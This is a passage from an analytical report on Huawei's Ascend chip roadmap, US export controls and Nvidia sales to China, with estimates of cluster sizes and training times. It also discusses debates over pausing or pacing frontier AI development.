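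For now, Nvidia's sales to China do not reduce Huawei's, because Huawei is short of chips rather than buyers, according to Xu. As long as customers want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make, if one company uses H200s instead, another will buy the Ascend chips. The H200s therefore add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's output. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would equal 600,000 H100s on Epoch AI's measure, or about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

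Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei by forcing it to cut prices. If a 950DT now costs $20,000 and large H200 sales made Huawei undo its recent 60% price increase, the price would fall to $12,500. Huawei would then lose about $2.4 billion on the 320,000 chips that Epoch AI expects it to make this year. That is roughly 2% of its 2025 revenue and would hardly stop work on the 960.

A better reply from supporters of sales is that developers' long-term habits matter more than this year's revenue. A laboratory that trains on Nvidia's chips writes its code for CUDA, hires people who know CUDA and reports its problems to Nvidia. Huawei then misses the heavy use that would expose faults in its own software. Once Huawei has enough chips for everyone, those habits will affect how many developers want to switch.

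Beijing is still refusing good chips that are ready for delivery, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. This is some evidence that habits matter. Feldgoise's explanation is that Beijing wants to build demand for Chinese chips, which makes sense only if buying Nvidia's now would reduce that demand later. Beijing may also have other motives, such as fear of relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

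That fear is also the main weakness of the reply, because habits depend on a reliable supply and Chinese buyers have not had one. They lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and gained conditional access to the H200 in January 2026, but Nvidia stopped shipping it in November. Whatever a sensible buyer thinks of Nvidia's chips, it would respond by making its software easier to move to other chips. DeepSeek took a step in that direction when it decided to publish Ascend versions of its main software components.

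The habits argument also justifies fewer sales than its supporters usually want. A developer can keep its training team on CUDA with several thousand chips. If it bought 100,000, most would go to answering users' questions, where switching to Ascend is already easier. A government that cared mainly about habits could license small training clusters and refuse the rest. The January rule instead ties the limit to American sales, which are unrelated to how many chips it takes to keep developers on CUDA.

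Nvidia has become less insistent. On the day Kress announced the halt, Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the December hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and that Huang now said he supported it. Huang had just faced weeks of political pressure, so the shift may be a tactical retreat rather than a change of mind.

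### What the new dates add

The earlier release of the 960DT matters most for the argument about selling the H200, because US export ceilings are fixed while Huawei's chips are getting faster. The table applies BIS's formula to Huawei's announced speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6.5 TB/s | Since January 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | On sale in the US |
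| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 TB/s | First cluster in September 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s | "Ready" in Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | 32,000 | Not given | "Ready" in Q3 2027 |

The H200 is clearly better than the 950DT today. The 960DT should match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth, so the best Nvidia chip that Washington will license is about to fall behind the best Chinese chip on paper. The new date could bring this forward by up to nine months, depending on what Huawei means by "ready". H200s would still sell in 2027 because Huawei won't have enough 960DTs to meet demand, but they would no longer give developers a strong technical reason to stay with Nvidia.

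The 960PR would exceed even the ceiling on arithmetic speed. Nvidia could then argue that Washington was refusing to license chips slower than one Huawei sells at home, and ask for permission to sell Blackwell. If the AI Overwatch Act passes around the end of the year, it would rule out those sales until at least mid-2028. Defenders of the ceiling can reply that total computing power matters more than the speed of a single chip, and that Nvidia could deliver as much in months as Huawei produces in a year.

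The new dates are much weaker evidence of whether the controls pushed Huawei to work faster. Huawei moved up the 960's release date between September 2025 and September 2026, a year in which Washington relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's chips and had not yet issued the November rule. That timing would be odd if new controls were the cause. Older controls may have had a delayed effect, but a simpler explanation is that the 960 probably uses the 950's manufacturing process. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have worked with TSMC's help and Nvidia competing openly.

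The dates are consistent with the case that controls limit output, because Huawei can finish a design early and still lack the memory to build it in quantity. Huawei benefits when its roadmap looks strong because customers may wait for its chips. Nvidia benefits too, because a ban looks pointless if China has a good substitute. Officials who defend the controls benefit when the roadmap looks weak. Shipments will be harder for any of them to dispute. Chinese HBM production at the 2026 level would be enough for about 80,000 full-sized 960DTs. If Huawei ships several hundred thousand of them in 2027 without foreign memory, the controls on HBM will have become ineffective sooner than Epoch AI expects.

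## What the roadmap means for Chinese AI developers and the AI race

Liao Heng expects China to have six or seven frontier AI laboratories over the next two years, all aiming to train language models with 10 to 40 trillion weights. According to LiveNews.co.nz, he told journalists on 17 September 2026 that language models had already reached about 5 trillion weights and that at least three or four Chinese developers were in the first tier. Huawei sized its largest announced Atlas 950 cluster, with 256,000 chips, for such customers.

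### Liao's reasons for such large clusters

Liao sometimes rounded the number to 200,000. He justified it by the memory such models need and by the power supply of one data-centre campus, and called it "relatively conservative" for that supply.

Memory needs explain the size of a SuperPoD better than the size of a cluster. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight itself, its latest adjustment and the running averages that guide the next one. A model with 40 trillion weights needs about 640 terabytes, and one with 10 trillion needs 160. A SuperPoD with 8,192 950DTs would have almost 1,200 terabytes of HBM, enough for either model. The 1,024-chip version has 147, slightly too little even for the smaller one. The whole cluster has about 37,000 terabytes. Intermediate results also take up memory, but developers would need so many chips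 mainly to finish training in a reasonable time.

Liao's number looks conservative on power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes Huawei's own campus in Inner Mongolia, where a building due in early 2028 should add about 135 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that the finished campus will hold 75,600 950DTs. If they all go into that building, each needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of servers and links. At that rate, 256,000 chips need roughly 460 megawatts, while the largest American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has 1,246 megawatts.

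Chip supply is a much tighter limit. Six or seven clusters of 256,000 chips would need 1.5 to 1.8 million chips, about five times as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek alone reportedly wants 160,000, though TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. Liao's forecast of six or seven laboratories may still come true, but most of them will probably have to train on smaller clusters or on other suppliers' chips.

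### How long a training run would take

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) applies this rule to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion at a time. Assuming 35 trillion tokens of training text, the paper estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

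Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 10^27 operations, about 40 times as many. That would be enough to train a model with 40 trillion weights, the top of Liao's range, on roughly 110 trillion tokens, if the model used the same share of its weights for each token as K3. If the laboratory has 256,000 950DTs, each with a peak of 1 PFLOPS at FP8, and achieves the 35% utilisation that Huawei claims for large clusters, it can perform about 9 × 10^19 operations per second and finish the run in about 129 days.

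The table repeats the calculation at 20% utilisation, with 960DTs, and for two American sites.

| Cluster or site | H100-equivalents | Time at 35% | Time at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 Ascend 950DTs | 129,000 | 129 days | 226 days |
| 256,000 Ascend 960DTs | 259,000 | 65 days | 113 days |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 16 days | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 11 days | 20 days |

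*Computing power at the American sites is Epoch AI's estimate for late November 2026. The times assume that every chip works on the same run and never stops.*

Training runs do get interrupted in practice, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham are much less optimistic about Huawei's chips. They estimate that 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days to complete a run the size of K3's, with a range of 33 to 146 days. Scaling the central estimate to 256,000 chips and 10^27 operations gives about 400 days, which implies that the chips average only 11% of their FP8 peak. This could happen if, for example, the chips trained on 16-bit numbers at 30% utilisation and lost a quarter of the time to failures.

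Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into a new model, because developers also test designs and data, train smaller versions and refine the finished model. If so, even with the 129-day run, developing a model would occupy the whole cluster for almost two years.

### How far behind the largest American clusters

The 256,000-chip cluster would have about an eleventh of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, or about a sixth if it used 960DTs. Abilene's chips include 302,400 Nvidia B300s, which is 18% more chips than in Huawei's cluster, but they provide about six times as much computing power.

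Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that American developers do not necessarily use a whole site for one training run. A run using a quarter of Abilene would take about as long as one using all 256,000 of the 960DTs. Chinese sites may not be used entirely for one run either, because their owners also have users to serve.

Chinese sites already operating are smaller than Huawei's planned cluster. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from older 910Cs. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 at another Inner Mongolian site, which ByteDance may be using, and projects 388,000 there by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2 in early November. The share fell to 5.5% by the end of the month because Colossus 2 had grown by about a third.

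A working cluster of 256,000 950DTs would put Huawei about two years behind the United States, where the largest site passed 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, doubling the speed of each chip, as the 960DT does, offsets seven months of American construction.

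### Training, research and serving users

The size of a country's largest cluster matters most for training a very large model before anyone else. Its total computing power matters more for research, because laboratories can run thousands of smaller experiments at separate sites. Total computing power also determines how many developers can compete. China's total is larger than Huawei's output alone because it includes chips from Nvidia and Huawei's Chinese rivals.

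Huawei is strongest in inference, or running models for users, which requires chips with fast memory but doesn't require them all to be in one place. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten 950DTs in training but only about three in inference. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, three 950DTs cost 50% more than one B300, the chip in a GB300. A Chinese company can accept that extra cost if it cannot buy the B300.

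DeepSeek may be able to meet much of the demand from its paying users with a modest number of chips. In a leaked talk with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that these could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion with the smaller one. They estimate that paying users need 3 to 10 trillion a day. The planned 160,000 950DTs would leave a lot of room for growth, including for software agents, which use far more tokens than people do.

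A lead in serving users brings revenue and influence, and also helps with training. Developers now improve trained models by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Most of that work is inference, so a laboratory can do it on Ascend chips even if it still trains its base models on Nvidia chips.

### Does the computing gap keep Chinese labs behind?

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. According to The Decoder, it attributes Chinese models' ability to stay close to the frontier to smuggled chips, American computing power in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these developers, but independent observers confirm part of its account. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and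 colleagues, 2026), an account of the July conference in Shanghai, reports that frontier training in China still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips, which developers accessed through partners abroad.

The best evidence on the other side is that some good Chinese models seem to need little computing power. Western commentators have described Moonshot's K3 as frontier-class. Training it would have taken 27 times as many operations if all its weights were active for every token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so the estimate of K3's training operations could be well off, but it would have to be 40 times too low for the true figure to reach 10^27.

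Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and took about 10^25 operations to train. Meituan did not name the chips but said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which suggests they were something like Huawei's old 910B. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese hardware can already complete a very large training run. But LongCat performs well below the leading models, so it doesn't show that Chinese hardware is enough to match them.

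Chinese developers publish many of their efficient methods, so an American laboratory with ten times the computing power can use them too. These methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, which helps Chinese developers follow closely but gives them no obvious way to get ahead.

Cheap electricity saves Chinese AI developers little compared with the price of chips. A 950DT running all year at 1.8 kilowatts uses about $800 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even free power would save only 4% of an assumed $20,000 chip price each year. Plentiful power lets Chinese companies build large sites without waiting for power stations, but they currently have too few chips to fill them.

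Rented chips abroad have probably narrowed the gap more than either, and Washington can do more about them. If the November rule on remote access works, Ascend's training performance will matter much more than it does now. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support the development of a K3-sized model. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would be enough to develop three to six such models, but only if none of the chips were used to run models for customers.

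Open models let Chinese developers gain users without taking up Chinese computing power, because foreign companies can download the models and run them on their own chips. Developers usually earn little from this, however, and Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. He also notes press reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, which could weaken the advantage.

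Evidence from 2026 suggests that the shortage of computing power slows Chinese developers and limits how many large experiments they can run, but hasn't kept them from building models close to the frontier. Graylin similarly thinks the export controls work "narrowly while losing ground more broadly". The roadmap makes Chinese developers less likely to fall far behind if they lose access to Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't give them a way to overtake laboratories that can finish the same run in a tenth of the time.

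### Xu's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Five days later, a journalist asked Xu what Huawei thought of such calls. He replied that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and they may see risks that Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks from AI development", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). He added that development and risk management must be balanced.

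In China Economic Net's slightly different Chinese summary, Xu says that China still needs to speed up, and that it may come to share the American view once it really feels the risks. In this version, China would feel the risks as a result of going faster, rather than go faster because it feels them.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees with Xu's premise, saying that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). But Xu's conclusion doesn't follow. Chinese developers can read American reports of dangerous behaviour and test their own models for it before they reach the same level. Huawei also has a commercial interest in a faster pace, because it sells the chips that would be required.

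Several Chinese developers gave Graylin a better argument, which is that American restrictions make AI less safe because a laboratory short of chips is more likely to skimp on testing. That is plausible, but more chips would not necessarily go to safety tests. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as complying with government rules and seldom worry about losing control of their models.

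### What chip supply means for pauses and limits

The American proposals became more concrete on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards.

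Two days later, senior Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the idea of slowing down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wants rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

Chip supply makes China unlikely to catch up during a short pause in the United States, though this is a common objection to pausing. In six weeks, a cluster of 256,000 950DTs would do as much training as Colossus 2 does in under four days. In a related argument, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%.

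A pause of several years would be riskier. Matching today's Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million 960DTs, or roughly a year and a half of production at the rate Epoch AI expects Huawei to achieve with Chinese HBM in 2028. American laboratories could also lose their lead in models long before their lead in chips, because Chinese developers can improve their methods without a larger cluster. How long American laboratories could safely pause alone therefore depends more on how far Chinese models are behind theirs than on Huawei's roadmap.

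An agreement covering both countries would need a way to check compliance. Large clusters are hard to hide, and Epoch AI follows construction at Horinger by satellite, down to the fans on the cooling towers. But satellite images are much better for estimating a site's power than for identifying its chips. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after changing its view of which chips were inside, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed. A limit on training would probably also require inspectors or records of chip deliveries.

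Beijing also has to want such an agreement. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep AI chips and chipmaking machines from China and to act against smuggling and remote access. China's government dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance. A slowdown combined with chip restrictions would leave Chinese developers behind for longer, so they have little reason to join one on those terms.

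Xu's position could delay Chinese support for years. He wants developers to speed up until they feel the risks, but he expects China's shortage of AI hardware to last beyond 2029. Chinese developers may not reach that point on Huawei's chips this decade if it takes as much computing power as American laboratories have today, though they could reach it much sooner if efficient models like K3 are enough.
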